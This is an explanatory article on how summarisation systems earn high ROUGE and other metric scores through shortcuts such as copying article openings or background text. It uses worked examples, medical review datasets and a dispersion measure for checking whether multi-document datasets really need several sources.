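# Shortcuts in automatic summarisation: how systems score well without doing the task

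## What summarisation asks for and how scores are computed

Automatic summarisation uses software to turn one or more documents into a short text that keeps their main content. It produces news digests, overviews of product reviews and summaries of scientific literature. To evaluate a system, researchers usually run it on a set of test cases, score each output by how closely it resembles a summary written by a person, and average the scores. A system can get a high average by copying a passage, repeating the question or reusing stock phrases, and readers cannot detect this from the average alone.

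A system's input documents are its *sources*, and the human-written summary its output is compared against is the *reference summary*. An extractive system ranks the sentences in its sources and copies the best ones, while an abstractive system writes its own. Hybrid systems usually cut the material down first and then rewrite what remains. *Multi-document Summarization via Deep Learning Techniques* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) surveys all three kinds.

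Single-document summarisation uses one source, while multi-document summarisation uses several on the same subject, such as hundreds of short product reviews or a handful of long news articles. These sources repeat, supplement and contradict one another. Many systems join them end to end and process them as one long text, which Ma and colleagues observe to some extent turns the multi-document task into a single-document one. Marker symbols may show where each source begins, but the format doesn't force a system to compare the sources.

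### When the sources disagree

The hardest cases are in medicine. In a systematic review, researchers follow a documented procedure to gather all the relevant studies on a defined question, then report what those studies show together. According to *MS2* (DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021), one review takes a team one to two years. Reviewers define the question by its PICO elements: the patients or population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. For example, they might ask whether a new drug (intervention) reduces pain (outcome) in adults with migraine (patients) more than a placebo does (comparison). Authors seldom spell out the comparison, so many automatic tools leave it out and use only the other three elements, PIO.

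DeYoung and colleagues illustrate conflicting evidence with a 2013 review of chemotherapy after surgery for non-small cell lung cancer. One of its source studies reported that vinorelbine plus cisplatin extended survival in patients whose tumours surgeons had completely removed. Another found no survival benefit from CAP, a different cisplatin-based combination, and advised against it. Among patients with stage I disease, one study reported a benefit from chemotherapy and another again recommended against CAP. A system that copied any one of these findings would produce fluent, relevant text with a genuine source, but it would mislead readers about the evidence as a whole. A summariser has to compare the studies to see that the choice of drugs might explain the disagreement, and that disease stage alone cannot, since stage I patients appear on both sides.

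*Synthesis* means stating what the sources show taken together, including where they conflict. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, give the idea a mathematical form. Suppose each source $j$ in a set of $n$ sources carries a value $z_j$ for the property that matters, such as how well a treatment worked. The summary should then convey an aggregate of those values, which they take to be a weighted mean:

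$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j z_j$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ let a large, careful trial count for more than a small, poor one. Suppose three trials are scored 1 for a clear benefit and 0 for none. The first is small and showed a benefit (weight 0.3), while the other two are larger and showed none (weights 1.2 and 1.5). The aggregate is 0.3 divided by 3, or 0.1, which is close to no effect. A summary copied from the first trial would convey a value of 1.

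However, a mean is a simplification. Ten trials that found no effect can have the same mean as ten trials split evenly between help and harm, but the two sets need different summaries. The same study acknowledges this in its discussion of film reviews, where a good summary has to report any disagreement among critics.

Synthesis can also be difficult when the studies agree. One example in the 2023 study is a review of ibuprofen for children with migraine by Cochrane, an international non-profit that produces systematic reviews. The review covered two small trials, both with favourable results. In one, children improved twice as often with ibuprofen or acetaminophen as with placebo. The report of the other described ibuprofen as an "effective and well-tolerated agent". The reviewers wrote that low-quality evidence suggested the drug "appears to improve pain freedom", and added that they had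 little information on adverse events. They had to judge how far to trust the two results, and copying from the trial reports could not have produced that judgement because neither report contains it.

### Shortcuts, and copying that is not one

The idea of a shortcut comes from research on neural networks in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures with the same layout very well, but does no better than guessing when the positions change, because it learned location and ignored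 shape. In a more worrying case, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, partly from a metal token in the image, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

Ordinary testing could not have revealed the shortcut in either system. Researchers normally split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental regularity in the first is also present in the second. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such a test cannot distinguish a network that uses shape from one that uses location. Telling them apart requires test data in which the regularity does not hold.

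For summarisation, it is convenient to use *shortcut* to mean the regularity in the data that lets a system score well without doing the intended task. A summary can state the wrong finding and still get most of the marks, because its score measures resemblance to a reference and gives partial credit. This difficulty does not arise in the star-and-moon problem, where a network that relies on location at least gives the right label on the ordinary test.

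Copying is not in itself a shortcut. If three sentences of a news story contain its main facts, a system that finds and copies them has done the task. This can also be true when there are many sources. In their film-review experiments, DeYoung and colleagues used critics' reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and the short "critics consensus" that the website's staff write for each film. They measured the sentiment of each summary and correlated it with the share of critics who liked the film. One system, QT, only copies. It groups similar sentences from the reviews into clusters and picks representative ones. Its correlation was 0.788, compared with 0.783 for Flan-T5-XL, the best of the models they trained to write their own text, and 0.836 for the human-written summaries. QT therefore conveyed the critics' overall opinion about as well as the best trained model, plausibly because clustering favours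 sentences whose opinions many reviews share.

Copying becomes a shortcut when it replaces the selection or weighing that the task requires. A system that copies the opening of whichever source comes first is not selecting content. Similarly, a system has not weighed the lung cancer trials if it would have copied the same favourable sentence whatever the other studies had found.

### Counting shared words

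ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, is a family of metrics that Chin-Yew Lin published in its standard form in 2004. ROUGE-N counts the sequences of N words, or *n-grams*, that a system's summary shares with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Write $S(g)$ for the number of times an n-gram $g$ occurs in the system's summary and $R(g)$ for the number of times it occurs in the reference. The number of matches is

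$$M = \sum_{g} \min\big(S(g),\, R(g)\big)$$

The minimum stops a system from earning credit by repeating one word: if the reference contains "the" once, only one "the" can match. Precision is the share of the system's n-grams that match, recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that match, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{M}{\sum_{g} S(g)} \qquad\quad R = \frac{M}{\sum_{g} R(g)} \qquad\quad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

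ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of n-grams. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Precision is its length divided by the length of the system's summary, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference.

Now take the reference summary "the drug reduces pain in adults with migraine", which has eight words, and three possible outputs:

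- a correct paraphrase: "adults suffering migraines hurt less after taking it"
- the question restated: "the effect of the drug on pain in adults with migraine"
- the opposite finding: "the drug worsens pain in adults with migraine"

| Output | Words | Matching words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
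| Question restated | 11 | 7 | 7/11 | 7/8 | 0.737 | 0.588 | 0.737 |
| Opposite finding | 8 | 7 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.875 |

The paraphrase shares only the word "adults" with the reference, since "migraines" and "migraine" count as different words. The restated question shares "the", "drug", "pain", "in", "adults", "with" and "migraine", but its second "the" doesn't count as a match. The opposite finding shares the same seven words and has fewer extra ones, so it scores highest. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L rank the three outputs in the same order.

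The PICO elements explain the result. Seven of the eight words in the reference name the drug, the patients and the outcome, all of which a system could take straight from the question. The other word, "reduces", gives the *effect direction*, which is whether the treatment helps, harms or makes no difference. ROUGE gives every word the same weight, so the effect direction accounts for only an eighth of the score. Its share is even smaller in a longer summary. In one of the medical datasets discussed below, the conclusions average 75 words, and one wrong verb in a text of that length lowers the score by about 0.013.

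Better word matching helps only the paraphrase. Stemming, which strips word endings before the comparison, would match "migraines" with "migraine" and raise the paraphrase's score from 0.125 to 0.25. *ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018) adds a dictionary of synonyms. In its example, a short, accurate summary of opinions about a phone scores only 0.571, partly because it has "screen" where the reference has "display", and the dictionary raises the score to 0.667. Neither method lowers the score of the output that states the opposite finding, because that output already matches the reference on every word except the one that reverses the meaning.

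Averaging over a large test set cancels out such accidents only if they fall at random, some raising scores and some lowering them. It has no effect on an error that goes the same way in every case. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 questions like the migraine one, and the correct finding is "reduces" in half of them and "worsens" in the other half. One system reads the trials and reports every finding correctly in the reference's own words, so it averages 1.0. A second system ignores the trials and always writes "reduces". It scores 1.0 on half the cases and 0.875 on the rest, for an average of 0.9375. A third reads the trials and gets every finding right, but words it as freely as the paraphrase above, so it averages about 0.125. The second system outscores the third even though the third made no mistakes, and the averages would be the same with a million questions.

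Ganesan defends ROUGE by arguing that its faults matter much less when researchers compare several systems on one task, since they then look at relative improvement rather than the absolute score. This argument holds if the faults affect all the systems equally, but not if one system relies on the shortcut more than another, which is the situation an evaluator needs to detect.

The film-review experiments show this happening. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that DeYoung and colleagues tested in 2023, tracked the critics best, with a correlation of 0.900, but its ROUGE-1 was only 0.166. Flan-T5-XL had the best ROUGE-1, 0.262, and a correlation of 0.783. QT, the copying system, had the lowest ROUGE-1, 0.122. Length accounts for some of this, because GPT-4's summaries averaged 133 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 31 for the references, which lowers precision and leaves more room to express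 an opinion. Even so, anyone who chose a system by ROUGE would have rejected GPT-4 and QT, the two that conveyed the consensus most faithfully. DeYoung and colleagues themselves used ROUGE-1 on held-out data to pick the best version of each model they trained.

ROUGE has a further limitation when there are several sources. It compares the summary only with the reference, not with the sources, so a given summary gets the same score whether the system drew on twenty studies, one or none. Ma and colleagues list the lack of metrics designed for multi-document summarisation among the field's open problems. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) cites work since 2009 on ROUGE's poor correlation with human judgement, and notes that automatic metrics also miss errors such as incorrect names and numbers.

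### Scores that look beyond the wording

BERTScore also compares the summary with the reference, but it matches words by similarity of meaning instead of requiring exact matches. A language model turns each word of both texts into a list of numbers that reflects the word and its context. The metric pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities into precision, recall and F1. "Hurt" can now count as a partial match for "pain". "Worsens" may also count as a fairly close match for "reduces", since the two words appear in much the same contexts.

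A factuality metric measures whether the sources support the summary, so it needs no reference summary. Some of these metrics use a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Others generate questions from the summary, answer them once from the summary and once from the sources, and check that the answers agree. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the summary, instructions and often the sources, and returns a grade or picks the better of two summaries. Factuality metrics and LLM judges can both detect a reversed finding that ROUGE would score highly, but deliberate attempts to fool them expose other weaknesses.

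Medical researchers have also built metrics around the direction of an effect. Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, trained a classifier to estimate whether a text reports a significant difference between treatments. They ran it on the reference and the system's summary and measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were. Their version merged significant increases and decreases into one category, so "reduces pain" and "worsens pain" would count as agreement. Delta-EI, the successor that DeYoung and colleagues published the following year, keeps "increases", "decreases" and "no change" apart. It is 0 when the two texts agree completely and about 0.83 when the classifier is certain of a different direction for each. In the migraine example, it would catch the reversed finding if the classifier labelled both sentences correctly.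 The restated question reports no finding, but the classifier still has to divide its probability among the three directions, so the score is partly a guess.

These metrics have supplemented ROUGE but not replaced it. For example, a 2022 competition in summarising medical literature reviews ranked its entries by ROUGE, BERTScore and Delta-EI, according to *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023).

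### Two collections of medical reviews

That competition used two datasets, MS^2 and Cochrane, and much of the evidence about shortcuts comes from them.

MS^2 contains about 20,000 reviews and 470,000 studies, an average of 23 per review. To build it, DeYoung and colleagues searched a large archive of scientific papers for the phrase "systematic review", filtered the 220,000 matches, and used a classifier to sort the sentences of each remaining abstract. Sentences stating the review's question became the *background text*, and those stating its overall findings became the reference summary. The researchers discarded everything else, such as methods and detailed results. The classifier was much less reliable at identifying findings than questions. They checked all 4,519 findings sentences in the test set by hand and corrected 1,109 of them, about a quarter. They did not check the training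 set this way, so systems trained on MS^2 learn from some references that are not really conclusions.

The sources in MS^2 often conflict, though the rate is hard to determine. Only 53.8% of the effect directions that the researchers' software found in the studies matched the direction in the corresponding review. Some of the mismatch is software error, because the program paired every treatment in an abstract with every outcome, including pairs that no study had tested. "No change" was by far the most common label, at 61% for studies and 57% for reviews, so study and review labels would agree about 44% of the time even if they were unrelated. By this measure, the direction of a single study is a weak guide to the conclusion of its review, and a system that copies one study's finding runs a considerable risk of misstating that conclusion.

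The Cochrane dataset is smaller and cleaner. Wallace and colleagues built the original version from 4,528 Cochrane reviews, with an average of ten trials each, and Wang and colleagues put the competition version at about 4,600 reviews. The reference summaries are the sections of the review abstracts that the reviewers themselves headed "Authors' conclusions", so no classifier had to find them. (The 2023 study of synthesis uses a separate set of about 2,600 Cochrane reviews.) Early systems could not take in all the trial abstracts. Ten abstracts total about 2,450 words, and BART, the model Wallace and colleagues used, accepted only 1,024 tokens. They filled the space with titles first, then with sentences from the beginnings and ends of the abstracts, so the system usually had to write its conclusion without much of the evidence.

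The two datasets also differ in how much of the answer is included in the input. An MS^2 system receives the background text along with the studies, and in one of the original designs the software attached that text to each study separately. The background text names the patients, the treatment and the outcome, so the system has this information before it processes any results, and some medical systems do little more than restate it. Cochrane systems receive no background text, but they do receive the trial titles, and a title such as "Colistin inhalation therapy in cystic fibrosis patients" names the treatment and the patients.

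## Comparing a system with trivial baselines

An average ROUGE score means little on its own. The easiest way to interpret it is to compare it with the score of a *trivial baseline*, a fixed rule that produces text without summarising anything, such as copying the first three sentences of an article. An evaluator runs the rule on the same test cases, scores its output with the same metric and checks how far the system beats it. If the gap is small, the system's score is no evidence that it did more than the rule.

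The choice of rule depends on what the system receives:

| Rule | Where it fits | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first three sentences | A single news article | The main content is at the top |
| Copy the first sentence of every source | Several sources | The openings already cover the reference |
| Use the reference summary of a different case, of similar length | Any dataset | Stock wording and the right length earn marks |
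| Copy the background text or abstract | Datasets that supply one along with the sources | The reference repeats the question |
| Copy the source closest to the reference | Several sources | One source is nearly enough |

Finding the source closest to the reference requires the reference, which no system has when it writes its summary. Researchers call this kind of rule an *oracle*. It helps diagnose a dataset by measuring how much of the reference a single source could supply. But engineers could not build a summariser that works this way, so scoring below the oracle does not show that a system is worse than a usable alternative. The random summary also uses a little information from the reference if the evaluator matches their lengths.

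### The first three sentences of a news article

The best-known case involves CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of online news articles paired with short highlights. In 2017, See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, presented a neural network that could either copy words from the article or choose them from a fixed vocabulary, with an added mechanism to stop it repeating itself. They estimated that it beat the only earlier abstractive system on the full dataset by at least two ROUGE points. (Published tables usually multiply ROUGE by 100, so an F1 of 0.4 becomes 40 points.) It still lost to the first three sentences:

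| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |
| Network with copying and repetition control | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| Network with copying only | 36.44 | 15.66 | 33.42 |
| Network with neither | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |

The 95% confidence intervals were at most ±0.25 points, so the ROUGE-L scores are practically level, but the ROUGE-1 deficit is real. The network also scored lower than the rule on METEOR (18.72 against 22.21), even though METEOR credits word stems, synonyms and paraphrases as well as exact matches.

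Part of the explanation is that journalists put the most newsworthy information first and the background later, a layout known as the inverted pyramid. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick out the most important sentences in 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Nearly 60% of the important content was in the first third of the article, about 25% in the second and 15% in the last. See and colleagues had already noticed the same pattern when their network scored higher with only the first 400 tokens of each article than with the first 800.

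People also disagree about what belongs in a summary. Articles in this dataset average 39 sentences, and See and colleagues point out that there are many equally good ways to choose three or four highlights from them. Paraphrasing adds more options. For a story about people-smuggling, they suggest "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" as a valid summary, but it gets a ROUGE score of zero against the actual reference. Kryściński and colleagues measured the disagreement by having five people summarise each article and mark the sentences they had relied on. At least three of the five agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article, in articles averaging about 17 sentences. When the researchers supplied three questions for the summary to answer, the figure rose to 1.4. If nobody can predict which details a reference will include, copying the opening word for word is a safe way to get a good ROUGE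 score.

Scores improved very little over two more years of work. Kryściński and colleagues collected the outputs of 13 neural systems, and only eight beat the baseline rule on ROUGE-1, the best by 1.35 points. Higher scores were possible on this dataset, since an oracle that extracts text using the reference summary reached 93.36.

### Five datasets with several sources

A set of medical trials or cited papers lacks the known layout of a news article, so it was less obvious which simple rule might do well with many sources. Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tried several in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*. They wanted to explain why some systems' scores hardly fell when a search engine supplied many of the wrong sources. One possibility was that those systems had never relied much on the sources.

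Their datasets cover three kinds of text. Multi-News and WCEP-10 consist of news stories, with summaries from the website Newser and from Wikipedia's Current Events Portal. In Multi-XScience, the system receives a scientific paper's abstract and the abstracts of papers it cites, and has to write the paper's related-work section. MS^2 and Cochrane are the medical collections. The table gives the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L for the best trained system and for each rule:

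| Dataset | Best system | Random summary | First sentence of every source | Closest source (oracle) | First sentence of closest source (oracle) | Background text or abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | 31.7 | 13.4 | 16.4 | 27.6 | 9.9 | n/a |
| WCEP-10 | 35.8 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 20.5 | 25.9 | n/a |
| Multi-XScience | 18.3 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 17.5 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| MS^2 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 15.7 | 19.5 |
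| Cochrane | 17.4 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 13.9 | n/a |

The medical scores come from validation data, because the test references are not public.

On MS^2, copying the background text scored only 0.2 points lower than a system that had read every study. The background text contains none of the review's findings, so reading the studies added almost nothing to the score. On Cochrane, the conclusions of an unrelated review scored 12.4, which is 71% of the best system's score, presumably because reviewers phrase their conclusions in similar ways whatever the treatment. The corresponding share was 66% on Multi-XScience, 47% on MS^2, 42% on Multi-News and 22% on WCEP-10.

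The two news datasets therefore look much better, but beating a random summary by 18.3 points shows only that the Multi-News system wrote about the right events. Copying a single article scored 27.6 on the same dataset, or 87% of the best system's score, although the article was chosen using the reference summary.

Length also affects these gaps, and it can make a rule look worse than its content deserves. Suppose the reference has $r$ words and the rule copies a text of $c$ words, where $c$ is at least $r$. Even if the copied text contains every word of the reference, there can be no more than $r$ matches, so

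$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{r+c} \le \frac{2r}{r+c}$$

In WCEP-10, the average reference has 33 words and the average article 494, so a typical article used whole as the summary can score at most about 12.5 ROUGE-1 points. The closest-source rule averaged 20.5, presumably because choosing the source with the highest F1 favours short articles. In Multi-XScience, the averages are 125 and 153 words, and the cap is about 90 points. Length therefore explains some of the difference between the 15.3 points lost on WCEP-10 and the 0.8 lost on Multi-XScience. It also explains why, in MS^2, the title of the closest study outscored the whole abstract by 3.6 points. An evaluator can reduce this effect by cutting each rule's output to the usual length of a reference.

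### What a tie proves

Giorgi and colleagues say only that their systems could be exploiting the heuristic of copying the background text. The MS^2 row does not prove that the system was doing so, because very different outputs can resemble a reference equally closely. In the migraine example, where the reference is "the drug reduces pain in adults with migraine", the restated question has a ROUGE-1 of 0.737. So does "the trials show that the drug reduces migraine pain in adults", which also has eleven words and seven matches. The restated question reports no finding, yet it has the same ROUGE-1 as the output that reports the correct one, and a higher ROUGE-2 (0.588 against 0.471).

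A tie therefore shows that this metric, on this dataset, cannot distinguish the system from the rule. To find out whether the system follows the rule, an evaluator has to look at its output. For MS^2, researchers found more direct evidence of copying by comparing the summaries with the background text.

For news, Kryściński and colleagues ran this kind of comparison by scoring the 13 systems a second time, with the article's first three sentences in place of the reference. Every system's output was far closer to the opening than to the human-written summary, but by widely varying amounts. Wu and Hu's system scored 41.25 against the references and 78.68 against the opening, while Gehrmann and colleagues' system scored 41.53 and 52.25. Overlap with the opening in four-word sequences, a better sign of copying, was 73.12 for Wu and Hu's system and 29.61 for Gehrmann and colleagues'. The two systems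 are 0.28 points apart on the usual test and both are close to the baseline, but Wu and Hu's was mostly reproducing the opening, which Gehrmann and colleagues' did much less.

Even a large overlap with the opening is ambiguous in news, because a system that selected content well would often choose the opening too. Shuffling the sentences in the training articles helps show whether a system relies on position. According to *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (2019), Kedzie and colleagues found a year earlier that up to 58% of the sentences their systems selected came from the article's opening. When they trained the systems on articles with the sentences in random order, performance dropped considerably on news but not on other kinds of text. Much of what the systems learned from news must therefore have been where to find the important sentences.

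Improvements reported in other papers help show whether a gap is large enough to matter. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found an average reported improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/Daily Mail. The 0.2-point gap on MS^2 is smaller than that average, and the 0.8-point gap on Multi-XScience is only slightly larger. Every other gap in the table is at least 2.3 points. This comparison is rough because the average comes from a single news dataset and uses only ROUGE-1, while the table averages three versions of ROUGE.

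A difference of half a ROUGE-1 point may not reflect a real difference in quality. Deutsch and colleagues took two sets of human ratings of CNN/Daily Mail systems and checked how often ROUGE-1 ranked pairs of systems in the same order as people did. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the rankings always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. Over all pairs, τ was 0.45 in one set and 0.73 in the other. For pairs within half a point of each other, it fell to 0.08 and 0.0. Few pairs were that close (about 24 in the first set), so these estimates are uncertain, but they provide no evidence that ROUGE is reliable for small gaps.

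Ordinary variation between training runs and set-ups can be even larger. Giorgi and colleagues trained their own MS^2 system, and its three ROUGE scores average 19.7. The scores they list as previously reported for the same model on the same dataset average 18.0. Copying the background text scored 19.5, so the system beats copying in their own run but not in the previously reported results.

### Baselines for large language models

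The first-three-sentences rule is still hard to beat on some news collections. *Naver-News-KO* (Kim, 2026) describes 27,400 Korean articles with abstracts by the outlets' own editors. On ROUGE-1, the rule scored 55.1, Gemma-2B, a small language model that Kim fine-tuned on the collection, scored 55.3, and KoBART, a Korean version of BART, scored 56.6. On BERTScore, Gemma scored lower than the rule, at 78.3 against 79.7.

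Kim blames the corpus more than the model. Editors routinely write these abstracts by tidying up the article's opening, so near-copies score better, and Gemma tended to paraphrase. In the outputs Kim sampled, Gemma's Korean was more fluent than KoBART's. KoBART's lead of 1.5 points is also uncertain, because it rests on one training run and 16.8% of the test articles have a near-duplicate headline in the training set. Such duplicates can give a trained model an advantage over a rule that learns nothing.

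This check underrates larger models that write freely. In experiments by Giorgi and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 23.9 on Multi-News, 7.5 points above a baseline that copies the first sentence of every source and 7.8 below the best fine-tuned system. On WCEP-10 it scored 26.4, only half a point above a baseline that copies the first sentence of the closest source.

In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) tested GPT-5 on 100 examples from each of eight datasets, using the same average of three ROUGE scores. GPT-5 scored 19.6 on CNN/Daily Mail, where copying the first three sentences scores 31.5 by See and colleagues' figures. Papers compute ROUGE-L in different ways, which makes such comparisons risky, but here the baseline would nearly match GPT-5 even with a ROUGE-L of zero, because ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 alone contribute 19.3 points to its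 average. On Multi-News, GPT-5 scored 18.8, only 2.4 points more than copying the first sentence of every source.

Yet when Yuan and Zhang asked people to rate summaries from five of their set-ups, GPT-5 scored highest on faithfulness (4.42) and did well on completeness (4.48). It scored lowest on conciseness (3.17), and extra length lowers ROUGE precision. Losing to a trivial baseline on ROUGE is therefore weak evidence against a model that paraphrases.

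An evaluator could switch to a different metric, but the baselines have to be scored on that one as well. *BriefMe* provides a striking example. In this benchmark, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *BriefMe*, asked models to condense sections of US Supreme Court briefs into one-line headings, and scored two trivial rules beside them. One metric was SummaC, a factuality metric that estimates whether the source implies the summary. The other was an LLM judge that graded headings from 1 to 5:

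| Heading | SummaC, sentence level | SummaC, paragraph level | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence from the section | 90.1 | 35.2 | 2.1 |
| First sentence of the section | 90.7 | 35.4 | 2.1 |
| Lawyers' own heading | 35.5 | 38.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 29.3 | 34.5 | 4.2 |

At the sentence level, a randomly picked sentence scores more than twice as high as the lawyers' headings. Because that sentence is copied word for word from the section, the section always supports it, whether or not it captures the argument. The paragraph-level version removes this advantage but leaves all four outputs within 3.5 points of one another. Only the LLM judge clearly separates the rules from the real headings. Its score for the lawyers' headings is somewhat inflated, because Woo and colleagues used the same judge to discard the roughly 43% of human headings that it rated 3 or lower.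 Before this filtering, the lawyers' headings averaged about 3.5, still well above either rule.

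## Checking whether the data require more than one document

Before running any system, evaluators can test a dataset by checking how many of the sources a writer would need to produce each reference summary. If one source is usually enough, a high score cannot show that a system combines sources, even if the system beats every trivial baseline by a wide margin.

Such a dataset also affects what systems learn. Training adjusts a network to make the words of each reference more probable given the input. If one article contains everything in the reference, a network can predict the reference about as well from that article as by comparing all ten, so learning to compare them would help little. An ordinary test set has the same property, so testing on it cannot reveal the problem. The other articles may still help a system choose its content, since a fact that nine out of ten articles repeat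 is probably important.

Researchers often assume without checking that multi-document summarisation datasets require several sources. *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2026), for example, describes Multi-News as requiring synthesis of potentially conflicting perspectives. *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?* (Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption by measuring *dispersion*, or how widely a summary's content is spread over its sources.

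### How the dispersion measure works

The calculation has four steps:

1. **Extract propositions.** Software splits the summary and every source into short statements, each built around one verb.
2. **Align them.** A language model called SuperPAL compares each proposition in the summary with each proposition in the sources and predicts which pairs convey the same information. A source *covers* a summary proposition if it contains at least one match.
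3. **Add sources greedily.** The software starts with the source that covers the most propositions, then repeatedly adds whichever source covers the most of those still missing.
4. **Compute the area above the coverage curve.** The curve shows the share of propositions covered by the first source, the first two, and so on. The area above it represents what they leave out.

In an example from the study, a summary reports that Arctic ice is melting, that this threatens the people who live there, and that sea levels could rise. All three sources mention the melting, but only the first mentions the threat to Arctic peoples and only the third mentions sea levels. No single source covers more than two of the three propositions, but the first and third together cover all of them.

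Let $cov_k$ be the number of propositions that the first $k$ sources cover, divided by the number that all $n$ sources cover together. The dispersion score is

$$AAC = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (1 - cov_k)$$

AAC stands for "area above the curve". Dividing by what all the sources cover removes any proposition that no source supports, such as one the summary's writer made up. The divisor outside the sum is always 10, however many sources there are.

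Now take two summaries of four sources, each with ten propositions that the sources cover between them:

| Sources used | Summary A: covered | Summary A: share missing | Summary B: covered | Summary B: share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 7 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Best two | 9 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Best three | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 |
| All four | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total missing** | | **0.4** | | **1.3** |
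| **Dispersion score** | | **0.04** | | **0.13** |

A writer could produce most of summary A from one source, while summary B needs all four.

Greedy selection can miss the best combination, because the best pair of sources may not include the best single source. Wolhandler and colleagues also searched every combination on two datasets, and the scores changed by no more than 0.1 on the scale used in their published tables. Those tables appear to multiply the formula's result by 100, so the two summaries above would score 4 and 13 on that scale.

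### Scores for the news datasets

The study covers Multi-News, WCEP-10 and two older series of news collections, DUC and TAC, for which people wrote summaries specially:

| Dataset | Sources per topic | Reference length (tokens) | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCEP-10 | 10 | 28 | 0.1 |
| Multi-News | 2.8 | 218 | 1.8 |
| TAC 2008–11 | 10 | 100 | 5.4 |
| DUC 2003–04 | 10 | 102 | 6.6 |
| DUC 2001–02 | 10 | 235 | 10.2 |
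| DUC 2005 | 30 | 250 | 13.4 |
| DUC 2006–07 | 25 | 250 | 16.5 |

If the scores are multiplied by 100, the missing shares for WCEP-10 add up to only about 0.01 per topic, so the best single article must cover about 99% of what all ten cover. For Multi-News, they add up to 0.18, so the best article covers at least 82% on average.

Human annotators found a similar pattern when they matched propositions by hand for nine Multi-News topics with four sources each. One source covered 70% of the summary's propositions and two covered 95%. The formula gives these topics a score between 3.5 and 4, about twice the average for the whole dataset, which has fewer sources per topic. The automatic measure produced a similar curve on the same nine topics, but nine are too few to establish how accurate it is.

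The length of the reference summaries explains part of the variation. DUC 2001–02 and DUC 2003–04 both have ten sources per topic, but the earlier references are more than twice as long and score 10.2, compared with 6.6 for the later ones. A short summary contains only the main facts, which most of the articles report, while a longer one adds details that perhaps only one article mentions. A WCEP-10 reference is a single sentence, so it has little content to spread across the sources.

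The number of sources also limits how high the score can go. Each source the greedy procedure adds contributes no more than the one before, so the first $k$ of $n$ sources always cover at least $k/n$ of the propositions. The missing shares can therefore add up to at most $(n-1)/2$, so the highest possible score is $5(n-1)$ on the published scale. This limit is 9 for Multi-News and 120 for DUC 2006–07. Multi-News scores a fifth of its limit and DUC 2006–07 about a seventh, so the content of a Multi-News summary is not unusually concentrated for a dataset with so few sources.

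Wolhandler and colleagues chose not to adjust their scores for the number of sources. They argue that a dataset where a summary needs five documents out of 20 should score higher than one where it needs two out of three, because the first requires more merging. That is the right choice for deciding which dataset would test a system most. It also means that the low Multi-News score reflects both how few articles its editors cited and how much those articles overlap.

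Topics within each dataset also vary widely. The standard deviation for Multi-News is 2.3, larger than the mean of 1.8, so some of its summaries draw on several articles. An evaluator who has to use Multi-News could report results for those topics separately.

### Systems and training on a single source

The measure also applies to system summaries. On DUC 2004, the references scored 7.2 and the study's five systems scored between 2.5 and 4.7. On TAC 2011, the references scored 4.6 and the systems between 1.9 and 3.9. Every system therefore drew on its sources less widely than the human writers did.

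Wolhandler and colleagues suspect that systems developed on more dispersed datasets write more dispersed summaries. Four of the five systems wrote more dispersed summaries on DUC, where the references are also more dispersed. However, one of the four was LexRank, which ranks sentences by their similarity to one another and needs no training. The difference may therefore come from the input articles rather than from what the systems learned.

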